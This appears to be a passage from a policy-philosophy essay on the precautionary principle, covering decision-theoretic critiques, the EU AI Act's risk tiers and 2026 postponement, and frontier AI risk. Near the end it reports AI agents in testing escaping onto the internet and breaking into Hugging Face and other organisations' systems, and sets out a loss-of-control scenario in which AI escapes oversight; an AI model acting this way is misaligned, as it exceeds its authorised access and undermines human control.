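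Weitzman did not take the infinity literally either. An economist can remove it by assuming a limit on how bad things can get, for example by assigning a finite value to the survival of civilisation. But the answer may depend heavily on that limit, and nobody knows where to put it. I think Nordhaus is right that the theorem does not justify unlimited spending. Weitzman's better point is that a precise estimate of a policy's benefits can come almost entirely from an assumption about outcomes nobody has observed. A regulator given such an estimate should ask how it changes with the assumption. If a reasonable change reverses the recommendation, she has no reliable expected value, which meets Gardiner's first condition.

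### Pascal's wager and the demand for evidence

Manson's objection that a precaution might itself cause disaster matters most when the feared harm is a catastrophe. Turner and Hartzell compare it to a well-known reply to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people should believe in God because unbelief might lead to eternal suffering, and no ordinary pleasure is worth that risk. Critics answer that there might be a God who punishes people for believing out of self-interest. The possibility of hell then gives no guidance, because both belief and unbelief might lead there.

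The bacterium raises the same problem, since it might ruin the world's soils but might also be the only way to stop a future crop disease. If the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to require a precaution, the regulator has to both release the bacterium and keep it in the greenhouse.

In *A Prudential Argument for Precaution under Uncertainty and High Risk*, Haller uses reasoning parallel to Pascal's to defend precaution when uncertain models of global systems predict catastrophe. Haller has more evidence to draw on than Pascal did, because scientists can test parts of a model against observations. That difference suggests the usual reply to Manson, which is to require some evidence that a catastrophe could happen before it can justify precaution. Hopster observes that scholars seem to agree, despite their other differences, that precaution requires a realistic possibility of harm.

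They have found it harder to say what "realistic" means. David Resnik asks for scientific arguments that a threat is plausible, such as a precedent, an analogy or a fit with established theory. He distinguishes plausible from probable, so a threat can be plausible even if people think it will almost certainly not happen. This test doesn't require probabilities that the regulator lacks, but a vivid story told in scientific terms might pass it too easily.

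A useful standard would require people to describe how the catastrophe would happen, offer evidence for each step, and account for any evidence against it. Before the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, began operating in 2008, some people feared that it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. They could describe a rough mechanism, but physicists answered that cosmic rays had been hitting the Earth and other bodies at higher energies for billions of years without destroying them. The greenhouse results for the bacterium are better evidence because researchers have observed the first step, the crowding out of other microbes. The unknown crop disease would fail this standard until someone had grounds to expect it.

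### Peterson's proof

The philosopher Martin Peterson thought the trouble went deeper than bad evidence. Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, offered a proof that no version of the principle is reasonable as a rule for decisions that may lead to fatal outcomes. He used four conditions, which he explained in plainer language in *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making* (2007):

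- Dominance: if one act turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, and better in some case, prefer it.
- Total order: the decision-maker can compare any two acts, and if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- Archimedes: if a worse non-fatal outcome becomes more likely at the expense of a better one, some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it.
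- Precaution: if two acts could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes, prefer the act that is less likely to do so.

Steel gives an example of the conflict between Archimedes and Precaution. One act has four equally likely results, worth +10, +5, −5 and −10, and only the last is fatal. A second act has the same possible results, but the chances of +10 and −10 are 15% each, and the chances of +5 and −5 are 35% each. It has a lower chance of the best result and a lower chance of death. Archimedes implies that some exchange of this kind leaves the two acts equally good, and on expected value this one does, since both average zero. But Precaution requires the decision-maker to prefer the second act because it is less likely to be fatal, and she can't prefer it while also considering the two acts equally good.

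Peterson's later versions of Precaution apply only if the probability of the fatal outcomes is not negligible and one act is sufficiently more likely than the other to cause them. These versions still contradict the other three conditions taken together. Peterson concluded that people should give up Precaution because the other three are fundamental to rationality.

Defenders of the principle usually reject the Archimedes condition. Boyer-Kassem (2017) points out in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* that Peterson introduced this condition himself and that it isn't part of standard decision theory. Anyone who thinks that ordinary gains can't compensate for a fatal outcome already rejects it. Steel objects that when likelihoods are only rough, there is no principled way to say which reduction in the likelihood of a fatal outcome would make up for the loss "exactly".

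Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, proves a similar result without assuming exact compensation or that people can compare every pair of outcomes or probabilities. The contradiction requires only one pair of options in which it is acceptable to choose the one that is sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe. To escape it by giving up the Archimedes condition, a defender has to say that no benefit, however large, could justify that choice. How strong a claim that is depends on how large a difference in probability counts as "sufficiently more likely".

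Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, examines two ways of allowing small catastrophic risks. One is to ignore small differences in risk, such as those below 0.1 percentage points. A regulator who does this might face three options. Option A has no risk of catastrophe, B has a risk of 0.06% and somewhat larger benefits, and C has a risk of 0.12% and still larger benefits. She prefers B to A and C to B, because she ignores each 0.06-point increase in risk. But she prefers A to C, because the total increase exceeds 0.1 points. Her preferences are circular, and a company could lead her from A to C one small change at a time.

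The other way is to ignore any risk below a fixed limit. If the limit is 0.1%, two independent projects with a risk of 0.06% each pass when she assesses them separately but fail when she assesses them together, because their combined risk is about 0.12%. Stefánsson shows that such a rule breaks a condition linking the ranking of the parts to the ranking of the whole. She could not judge products, regions or policies one at a time, and would have to assess together everything she will ever consider, which is impossible. She could instead give each project a share of a total limit, as engineers do with the permitted failure rate of an aircraft. The division would be somewhat arbitrary, but she would notice when the shares ran out.

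Stewart discusses a less drastic approach, based on work by the philosopher Isaac Levi, in which the regulator weighs expected values first and takes precautions afterwards. She starts with every probability that the evidence permits and keeps each option that has the highest expected value on at least one of them. She compares worst cases only among the options she has kept. Suppose credible estimates of the danger from the bacterium run from 0.5% to 5%. The full strain is best at the bottom of that range and the crippled strain at the top. Releasing nothing is never best, so she drops it. The crippled strain has a less bad worst outcome than the full strain, so she releases the crippled strain.

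Buchak reaches the same choice with a different method, which lets people give worse outcomes more weight than their probability without ignoring the better ones. In one of her examples, the weight on getting at least a given benefit is the square of its probability. With a 1% chance of harm, the full strain is then worth −5,000 + 0.99² × 5,100, or about −1.5, while the crippled strain is worth about 38.8. The full strain becomes the better choice only if the chance of harm is below about 0.6%, half the limit under expected value. Buchak defends using such weights in public policy by arguing that when we don't know how much risk other people would accept, we should assume they are as cautious as a reasonable person can be. Unlike Levi's method, hers needs a probability. But in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) she argues that this kind of caution is a better basis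 for the precautionary principle than a dislike of unknown probabilities.

Peterson would keep precaution as a rule about what to believe. In March 2006, six healthy volunteers in London became critically ill after researchers gave them all a first dose of an experimental antibody, TGN1412, at almost the same time. Peterson says the researchers should have expected a dangerous reaction until they had evidence against one, which would have led them to treat one volunteer at a time. He does not think the principle should have stopped the trial, because nobody can learn whether a drug is safe without eventually giving it to people. Testing on one person first is harder to apply to catastrophic risks, because it relies on the first failure being small.

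### When restraint could be catastrophic too

The example has so far assumed that releasing nothing is safe. Suppose instead that phosphate and natural gas are running short, and that without new ways of feeding crops, the shortage could cause a famine as bad as the one the bacterium might cause. Suppose also that the crippled strain is too weak to prevent a famine from the shortage. Every option then has a worst outcome of −5,000, so the regulator can't use maximin to choose between them.

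She might try to break the tie by describing the outcomes in more detail. If the famine from refusing would kill 2 billion people and the one from releasing would kill 1.9 billion, then under maximin she should release the full strain, even if the first famine had a one-in-a-million chance of happening and the second a one-in-three chance. Nobody can know these death tolls, and a small change to either estimate could reverse the decision, so the rule should not be trusted.

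Boyer-Kassem found that Peterson's version of Precaution also depends on how people describe the possibilities. In his example, a nuclear plant is leaking and a repair team can try one of two methods. To add illustrative figures, suppose the first method kills the team if a certain valve fails, which has a 10% chance of happening. The second kills them if any of five other parts explodes. Each part has a 4% chance of exploding, and no two can explode together, so the total risk is 20%. Peterson's formal version compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each method, so it favours the second, although that method is twice as likely to kill the team. If someone describes the five explosions as a single event, the recommendation switches to the first. Boyer-Kassem concludes that a sound rule has to take account of all the fatal outcomes of an act.

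When either option could lead to catastrophe, the regulator needs at least a rough comparison of how likely that is under each. Stefánsson discusses solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. A decision-maker may be unable to assign a probability to a climate disaster or to an unforeseen disaster caused by the cooling. She may still have good grounds to think that geoengineering would reduce the first probability by more than it would increase the second. If so, the cautious choice may be to go ahead. A critic can dispute her comparison, but can't settle the matter just by saying that geoengineering might end in disaster.

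Experiments that make viruses more infectious raise the same problem. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, treats strong versions of the precautionary principle as similar to maximin and more risk-averse than the Rio text. A leak from such an experiment might start a pandemic, which seems to favour a ban. Supporters answer that the work could help prevent a natural pandemic. A cautious regulator would ask whether the experiments have produced vaccines or warnings that safer research could not have provided. If they haven't, the danger comes mostly from allowing the experiments, and a ban is much easier to defend.

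### Conditions for a catastrophe exception

A rule that lets regulators depart from ordinary weighing should include at least these conditions:

1. **Scale and recovery.** The harm would affect a large part of society, and the survivors could not recover within a few generations.
2. **Evidence.** Someone has described how the catastrophe would happen and has evidence for the main steps. Any catastrophe that the precaution might cause has to meet the same standard.
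3. **Unreliable probabilities.** Credible estimates differ so much that they support different decisions. If they all support the same one, the regulator doesn't need an exception.
4. **A safer alternative.** At least one option makes the catastrophe clearly less likely, counting any that might result from restraint, and its own worst outcome is tolerable.
5. **Gains that people can forgo.** The benefits given up are modest compared with what the safer option secures, or people could still have them later. Saving many lives soon is not a modest benefit.
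6. **A limit on the total.** The regulator adds up the risk from repeated uses and separate projects, so that nobody can pass a large risk by dividing it into small ones.
7. **A limited remedy.** She rules out only the options that carry the catastrophic risk, chooses among the rest by ordinary weighing, and reconsiders when new evidence makes the catastrophe more or less credible.

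## Precaution and postponement in AI law

Most uses of AI do not risk catastrophe. A program that ranks job applicants may reject good candidates, and one that scores loan applications may discriminate, but a society can recover from both. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 covers such programs as well as the most capable AI models. Legislators had to decide which uses to ban, restrict or leave alone, often with little evidence of how much harm each would do.

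Both critics and supporters describe the Act as precautionary, but the phrase "precautionary principle" does not seem to appear in its text. The legislators relied mainly on their power to regulate the single market, not on the treaty article on the environment, which names the principle. They also left the phrase out of the recitals when they amended the Act in 2026. The law on gene-edited plants, by contrast, promises a precautionary approach. But many EU laws that name the principle do so only in their recitals, so a better test of whether a law is precautionary is who has to prove what under it.

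### What companies have to show

| Part of the Act | Who must show what | When | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices, such as social scoring | An authority must show that a system falls under a ban | Before and after sale | The legislators' judgement that the practice is unacceptable |
| High-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants | The provider must show that it has met the Act's requirements | Before sale, with monitoring afterwards | Mostly the provider's own tests and risk assessment |
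| General-purpose models with systemic risk | The provider must assess and reduce the risks, or argue that its model does not belong in this group | Around release and afterwards | Computing power used in training, then tests of the model |
| Everything else | Nobody has to show that the system is safe, but some providers must tell users that they are dealing with AI | From sale | None |

*An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) lists eight practices that the 2024 Act prohibits, with some exceptions. They include social scoring, collecting faces from the internet to build recognition databases, inferring emotions at work or school, and live facial recognition by police in public places. To enforce the ban on manipulative techniques, an authority must show significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it. For several of the other bans, the authority need not show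 any harm, and the provider, meaning the company that develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market, cannot escape the ban by proving that its system is safe.

Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, calls these bans a de facto application of the precautionary principle. The description suits live facial recognition, because nobody knows how people would behave in a city where the police could identify everyone on the street. It suits social scoring less well, because legislators banned that on the grounds that it is wrong for a government to grade its citizens, and further studies of its effects would hardly change their minds.

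Since 2 December 2026 the Act has also prohibited AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. These two bans are not precautionary, because legislators added them after such systems had come into widespread use. They still place a heavy burden on providers. A company that offers a general image generator breaks the law if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and it lacks adequate safeguards. The safeguards must match the state of the art and "demonstrably" prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. According to the law firm William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a provider that relied only on its terms of use would find it difficult to show this.

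The high-risk tier covers uses such as recruitment, credit scoring, exam grading, policing and the running of power grids. Before selling a system for one of these uses, the provider must identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from predictable misuse. It then carries out a conformity assessment against the Act's requirements, registers the system in an EU database and signs a declaration of conformity. After the sale, it must monitor the system and report serious incidents.

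This resembles prior authorisation, but in most cases no official examines the system first. Of the uses the Act lists by field, only biometric systems may need assessment by an outside body. AI inside products such as medical devices goes through the checks that product law already requires. A provider may also decide that its system poses no significant risk, even though the system is used in a listed field. It must record its reasons before the sale, and the authorities may ask to see them. The provider therefore bears the burden of proof, but also judges whether it has met that burden, at least until an authority checks.

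The provider must reduce risks to an acceptable level, but does not have to remove them all. Teichmann compares this to a rule in safety engineering known as ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". Under that rule, a company keeps reducing a risk until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. The legislators set no numerical limits for harms to people's rights. If a recruitment program wrongly rejected 30% of qualified men and 33% of qualified women, for example, the Act would not settle whether that gap was acceptable. Teichmann expects regulators and standards bodies to work out such limits over time.

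### A threshold in computing power

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have no single use to classify them by, so the Act gives them their own duties. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which roughly means they are capable enough to do serious harm across the EU. Under Article 51, which the German consultancy DATUREX reprints, the law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would reach that threshold in less than twelve days.

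The provider must notify the Commission when its model reaches the threshold. It may argue that the model is an exception, but the Commission decides. The threshold is the most precautionary feature of the Act because it applies without evidence of harm. It relies on the amount of computation used in training, which the provider knows before anybody has tested the model and which is only a sign that the model may be able to do harm. The threshold may cover a large but harmless model and miss a smaller, more efficiently trained one, so legislators told the Commission to adjust it as algorithms and hardware improve.

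The presumption has fairly mild consequences. The provider must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce the systemic risks; protect the model from theft; and report serious incidents. It does not need the Commission's approval before release. The Commission can demand changes or fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) describes this power in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

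### Risk tiers and scientific evaluation

Before a pesticide or food additive goes on sale, scientists at a public agency assess the company's studies of that substance. Under the AI Act, no scientific body checks a recruitment program for discrimination before employers start using it.

There are practical reasons for the difference. A pesticide's molecule stays the same for decades, but a software company may update its product every week, and an agency that reviewed each version would soon have a backlog. Some of AI's harms are also hard to measure in a laboratory. Fry describes how European inspectors check meat for bacteria known to cause illness, such as *Salmonella*. Nobody has a comparable test for whether an employer has unfairly excluded someone from a job, although researchers can compare a program's error rates for different groups.

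But tiers are crude. The same legal duties apply to a carefully tested recruitment program and a carelessly tested one, and if nobody thought to list a dangerous use, hardly any duties apply to it until the Commission adds it. Fry's more basic objection is that some AI systems present uncertainty instead of risk. If nobody can calculate how likely or how bad the outcomes are, ranking systems by "risk" gives a false impression of knowledge.

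The legislators could reasonably answer that they ranked uses by how much a failure would matter, which does not require probabilities. A wrong asylum decision is worse than a bad film recommendation, however often each occurs. But this makes the tiers largely political judgements, which the Commission's 2000 guidance said should come after a scientific evaluation.

### Whether the Act is too cautious

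The charge that precaution would damage European AI predates the Act, which the Commission proposed in 2021. In *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, argued that the principle would leave people with less AI, of lower quality and at higher prices. They were therefore criticising an attitude rather than the Act's provisions.

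The American Enterprise Institute's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) argues against the Act itself. It traces the law to the precautionary principle in the EU treaties and compares this approach with the approval of new drugs. It argues that regulators designed their risk-management methods for older AI systems that analysed large data sets, and that these methods suit language models poorly. It recommends rules for specific applications instead of general ones.

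The comparison with drugs goes too far. AEI describes a "rigorous testing and approval process" for high-risk systems, but most providers will assess their own. AEI also counted on a companion directive on liability, which the Commission later withdrew. The recommendation is closer to the Act than AEI suggests, since the high-risk tier already consists of specific applications. AEI's stronger point is that nobody can list in advance everything a language model may do, so a checklist can impose costs without preventing the harm. But being unable to foresee what a product will do is usually a reason for more care. That might mean monitoring and a power to withdraw the model, which the Act includes.

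Scholars such as Teichmann see the Act largely as proportionate regulation. It adds no new duties for most AI systems, and it lets companies sell high-risk systems that still carry some danger. Legislators thought the benefits justified that risk, but a strong precautionary principle would not allow it.

Both descriptions are partly right. The legislators asked for little evidence (E) before acting, but outside the bans they chose mild remedies (R). Both sides can still only predict whether even these remedies hold back innovation, because the high-risk duties had not yet taken effect at the end of 2026 and their effects could not be measured.

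### The innovation principle

Critics of precaution often propose an "innovation principle" in its place. In 2013 the heads of twelve large companies, several of them chemical manufacturers, asked the EU's leaders to weigh the effect on innovation whenever they considered a precautionary law. The Commission took up the idea in 2018, but it is not in the EU treaties. Under the modest version of the principle, officials only have to examine how a rule would affect innovation. Under a stronger version, governments must presume that new technologies are beneficial and may restrict them only after somebody has shown harm, which reverses the burden of proof in the Wingspread Statement.

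The strong versions of the precautionary principle and the innovation principle contradict each other. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, argues that the weak versions do not, because each requires a regulator to account for the losses from both mistaken restriction and mistaken permission. Kaivanto uses signal detection theory, which engineers developed to tell whether a faint radar signal is a plane or noise. The regulator divides the expected loss from wrongly stopping a technology by the expected loss from wrongly allowing it. She restricts the technology if the ratio is low, permits it if the ratio is high, and waits and monitors if the ratio is in between.

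In the solvent example, let p be the probability of cancer. The expected loss from mistakenly restricting the solvent is (1 − p) × 20, and the expected loss from mistakenly permitting it is p × 180. If p is 2%, these are 19.6 and 3.6, a ratio of about 5.4, so she permits the solvent. If p is 30%, they are 14 and 54, a ratio of about 0.26, so she restricts it. If the middle range runs from 0.5 to 2, she would wait and monitor whenever p was between about 5% and 18%.

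Kaivanto sees limited trials in regulatory sandboxes as a way to learn the ratio in this middle range. But Kaivanto thinks sandboxes suit general-purpose models badly, because a model with countless uses has no identifiable set of errors whose costs a regulator could estimate. The Act's legislators nevertheless rely on sandboxes for AI systems, and each member state must have at least one operating by 2 August 2027, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline 2026* (2026). The two positions are compatible if the sandbox tests a particular application of a model rather than the whole model.

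The reconciliation is less impressive than it looks, because Kaivanto defines the weak versions of both principles to require a full account of both errors, which is more than the Rio text requires. Since both versions then require the same calculation, their agreement is unsurprising. Companies and campaigners who accept the calculation can still disagree about the figures, as the two toxicologists do. Kaivanto does show what an honest supporter of either principle would have to produce, but neither side has produced it for the AI Act.

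### Postponing the high-risk duties

The duties for high-risk systems used in fields such as recruitment were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the Act. According to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*, talks failed in late April, but negotiators reached a deal on 7 May after nine hours. The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

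The rules for systems in the listed fields will now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. The rules for AI used as a safety component in products such as lifts, toys and medical devices will apply from 2 August 2028, a delay of one year. Legislators also moved machinery out of the Act's main regime, so the Commission will write AI requirements for machines under the law on machinery.

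The main reason for the delay was that technical standards were not ready. A company that follows an official standard can presume it complies with the law. Without one, it has to work out for itself what "acceptable" risk or "appropriate" accuracy means, and may guess wrong. Many member states had also been slow to set up the authorities and testing bodies the Act requires. Legislators concluded in the recitals that keeping the original date risked increasing costs significantly.

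The reasons for postponement are respectable, since a duty that companies cannot interpret and no authority can check may produce paperwork without much safety. But considering only two options made postponement seem more necessary than it was. A company can comply with the Act without a standard, though at greater expense, and legislators could have introduced the clearer duties on time, such as keeping records or letting a person overrule the system.

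The legislators also discussed the cost of applying the duties on time without estimating the harm from applying them late. They said they wanted to make compliance easier without reducing the Act's level of protection. That can be true of the protection people will have in 2028, but hardly of someone rejected for a job by an untested program in 2027. That person would still have rights under discrimination and data protection laws, so the delay leaves only a partial gap in protection, but nobody calculated how large it is.

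Some effects of the delay will continue after it ends. Under the Act's transitional rule, a system already on the market before the new date must meet the high-risk duties only if its design later changes significantly. One sale is enough to qualify, and the company may keep selling the same model. A recruitment program first sold in November 2027 could remain exempt as long as its design stays the same. The 2024 Act already contained a rule of this kind, but the postponement gives companies sixteen more months to qualify. Most software changes often, which should limit the number of permanent exemptions, and systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without a design change.

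According to Foxxe Labs' *EU AI Act's August 2026 Compliance Split*, a commentary from before the final deal, data protection authorities warned that the delay would be a step backwards, and civil society groups warned that it would weaken fundamental rights. The authorities had reason to be annoyed, because governments and standards bodies had caused much of the problem by missing their own deadlines. In Sweden v Commission, judges held the Commission to the date legislators had set for rules on endocrine disruptors. With the AI Act, the legislators moved the date themselves, as they are entitled to do, so nobody can ask a court to enforce the old one.

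The Commission originally wanted the duties to start once standards were available, or by a final date at the latest. Legislators preferred fixed dates, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to expect another extension. A fixed date removes the incentive to drag out work on standards, but the standards may still not be ready in time, so the same argument for delay could return in late 2027.

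### What applied in December 2026

The postponement left much of the Act in place. The original bans have applied since February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. Since August 2026, companies have had to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and to label synthetic images, sound and text in machine-readable form. Providers of systems already on sale had until 2 December to start this labelling. The two bans on sexual images took effect the same day, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The Commission opened draft guidelines on the bans for comment until 8 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

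The Commission's power to enforce the duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent the first formal requests on 24 August. In September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

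He was answering a question about accidents during testing. In July, AI agents that the American developer OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity task had escaped onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Another developer, Anthropic, then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three in which its models had entered other organisations' systems. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so some lawyers doubt that it covers these incidents, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. A Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

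No court has ruled on that interpretation. If judges reject it, the Act will have a serious gap for the most capable models, because its drafters assumed that danger begins when a company sells a product. That assumption is sensible for a toy or a lift, but a model that can break into other computers may do harm while its developer is still finding out what it can do.

Early in November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She added that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. She said that the Commission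 always begins with requests for information but could also open investigations. Later that month civil society groups urged EU leaders to support full enforcement (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

### The evidence dilemma

Governments often postpone AI rules because they want better evidence first. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities can advance quickly, sometimes in leaps, while evidence about their dangers accumulates slowly. A government that acts early may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary. If it waits for strong evidence, harm may occur before any protection is in place.

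How bad it is to act early depends on whether governments can correct a poor rule. Suppose that a rule written today has a 40% chance of targeting the real danger, and one written in two years an 80% chance. A well-aimed rule prevents harm worth 10 a year, and any rule costs 3 a year. Today's rule then brings an average gain of 1 a year and the later one a gain of 5. Over ten years, the totals are:

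| What the government does | Total |
|---|---|
| Acts now and improves the rule after two years | 42 |
| Waits two years for better evidence | 40 |
| Acts now and can never change the rule | 10 |
| Waits two years and learns nothing | 8 |

People who favor delaying regulation fear that a bad rule will be hard to change. Officials build careers around it, companies design products to fit it, and the legislature may not revisit it for years. The Omnibus is some evidence against this fear, since legislators amended the AI Act two years after adopting it. But they only just met their deadline, and companies that had prepared early for the high-risk duties had spent money sooner than they needed to.

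People who favor acting now doubt that evidence will emerge on its own. AI developers hold much of the information about what their models can do, and they have little reason to publish bad news unless a law requires it. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper and colleagues warn that a high standard of proof can help companies delay regulation, as it once helped tobacco firms. They recommend starting with rules that make developers produce and share information. Such rules are easy to correct and make the outcome in the last row of the table less likely, so even someone who wants to wait before doing anything stricter would find it hard to object to them. However, they offer little protection against harm that occurs before anyone has reviewed the information.

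### Anthropic's change of position

Anthropic supported this kind of modest rule until 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, why he thought such a rule was right and why he no longer thinks it is enough. In 2023 and 2024 he expected AI to become dangerous but could not say exactly how, or how best to test for it. Laws written then might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real risks, as Anthropic had seen happen with its own voluntary safety policy. He writes that a fixed list of requirements is likely to end with minor items taking up 95% of the effort while some of the biggest risks are left out.

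The company therefore supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that make developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. The aim was for governments to use what they learned to write more precise rules later.

By June 2026 Amodei thought the time for such rules had come. He cites Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose skill at cyberattacks had alarmed security experts. He now wants qualified outsiders to test every model above a certain level of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. He also wants a government to be able to block a model's release if the tests reveal an unacceptable risk. He compares this to the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. But he seems to leave it to the government to find a model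 too dangerous, whereas an aircraft maker has to show that its plane meets the standard.

Amodei presents the change as a response to evidence, which is accurate for cyberattacks. But he writes only that the risks from biological weapons "may soon follow", and that serious dangers from AI acting on its own may not be far behind. His proposal covers both, so it is partly precautionary. This is defensible, because an agency that waits for proof of a biological attack will act too late. Still, it means that he has lowered the standard of evidence he once applied, in addition to gathering more evidence. He continues to apply a higher standard to harsher measures, and would postpone rules like those for nuclear materials until models threaten humanity as a whole.

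Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the outcome. A large developer can afford mandatory tests more easily than a small one, though a threshold in computing power would exempt most small companies. The proposal would also let a government stop Anthropic's own products. Amodei, by contrast, wants drug regulators to prepare for faster approvals as AI improves the quality of new medicines. Someone who weighs the risks of acting too soon and too late can consistently want slower releases of AI models and quicker decisions on drugs discovered with them.

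In the United States, opponents of state laws like those Anthropic supported have tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove that provision. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and calling for a federal law to override them. Supporters of these efforts argue that companies cannot follow fifty different sets of rules and that a large state such as California would in effect set the rules for the whole country. That is a good argument for replacing state laws with a national one. Without a national law, a ban on state laws would delay regulation for a decade while the technology advanced, and the country would lose the chance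 to compare how different states' rules work.

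## Whether advanced AI meets the conditions for special precaution

The dispute over special precaution is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Legislators can defend a disclosure law for AI developers by weighing its costs and benefits in the ordinary way, but blocking a model's release or banning its development imposes a much greater burden. A regulator who wants to do either because of a possible catastrophe, but has no reliable estimate of its likelihood, needs the catastrophe exception. That exception applies only if society could not recover from the harm, there is evidence that the harm could happen, its probability can't be estimated reliably, and a safer option exists that doesn't give up too much. It also requires a limit on the total risk and a limited remedy.

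### Which harms would last

The gravest lasting harm people fear from AI is loss of human control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The harm is therefore irreversible by definition, but that doesn't show it could happen. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) cites a scale with three degrees. A deviation does little harm and people can soon stop it, a bounded loss of control does severe harm but people can still stop it, and a strict loss of control is both severe and persistent. Only the last could meet the condition that society would not recover.

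Releasing a model's weights is irreversible in a different way. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can withdraw a dangerous model within hours. Bengio and colleagues point out that once the company publishes them, nobody can recall them, and users can remove the safeguards more easily. A regulator also has to consider what the model can do, because releasing a mediocre translation program is just as permanent but does no harm.

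People may also come to depend on AI so heavily that they can't easily stop using it. In the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), David Krueger, who runs a non-profit concerned with AI risks, warns that "we are handing over more and more power to it". People do this through thousands of separate decisions, most of which an employer or a ministry could reverse with some difficulty. The danger builds up over years, so Collingridge's advice to prefer technologies that are easy to correct suits it better than a ban.

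Ordinary AI accidents do not meet the conditions for special precaution. If a chatbot gives fatal medical advice, the company can correct the chatbot and other patients can learn to distrust it. Such accidents may justify strict rules, but regulators can weigh them as they weigh the side effects of drugs.

### The steps to a catastrophe

The condition on evidence requires an account of how the catastrophe would happen, with support for each main step. The usual account of a strict loss of control has four steps: developers build systems far more capable than people, the systems pursue goals that nobody intended, they escape oversight, and they acquire the means to kill or permanently subjugate humanity.

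The evidence for the first step has grown quickly. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems may soon do most AI research, which could reduce years of progress to months or less. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The paper cites figures from Anthropic, which reports that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026.

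Whether progress would then accelerate depends largely on the returns to research effort, r. When AI does all the research, improving the software has the same effect as adding researchers, but each further advance is also harder to find. Progress accelerates for as long as r stays above 1, and fades if r is below 1 because the growing difficulty outweighs the added research capacity. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research. At those values, and without other bottlenecks, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half.

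The estimates rely on little data and a simplified model, and there may well be other bottlenecks, such as the chips researchers need to test their ideas. If experiments must grow in proportion to the largest models, the limited evidence suggests that better software alone could not cause an explosion. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than people at the leading companies were.

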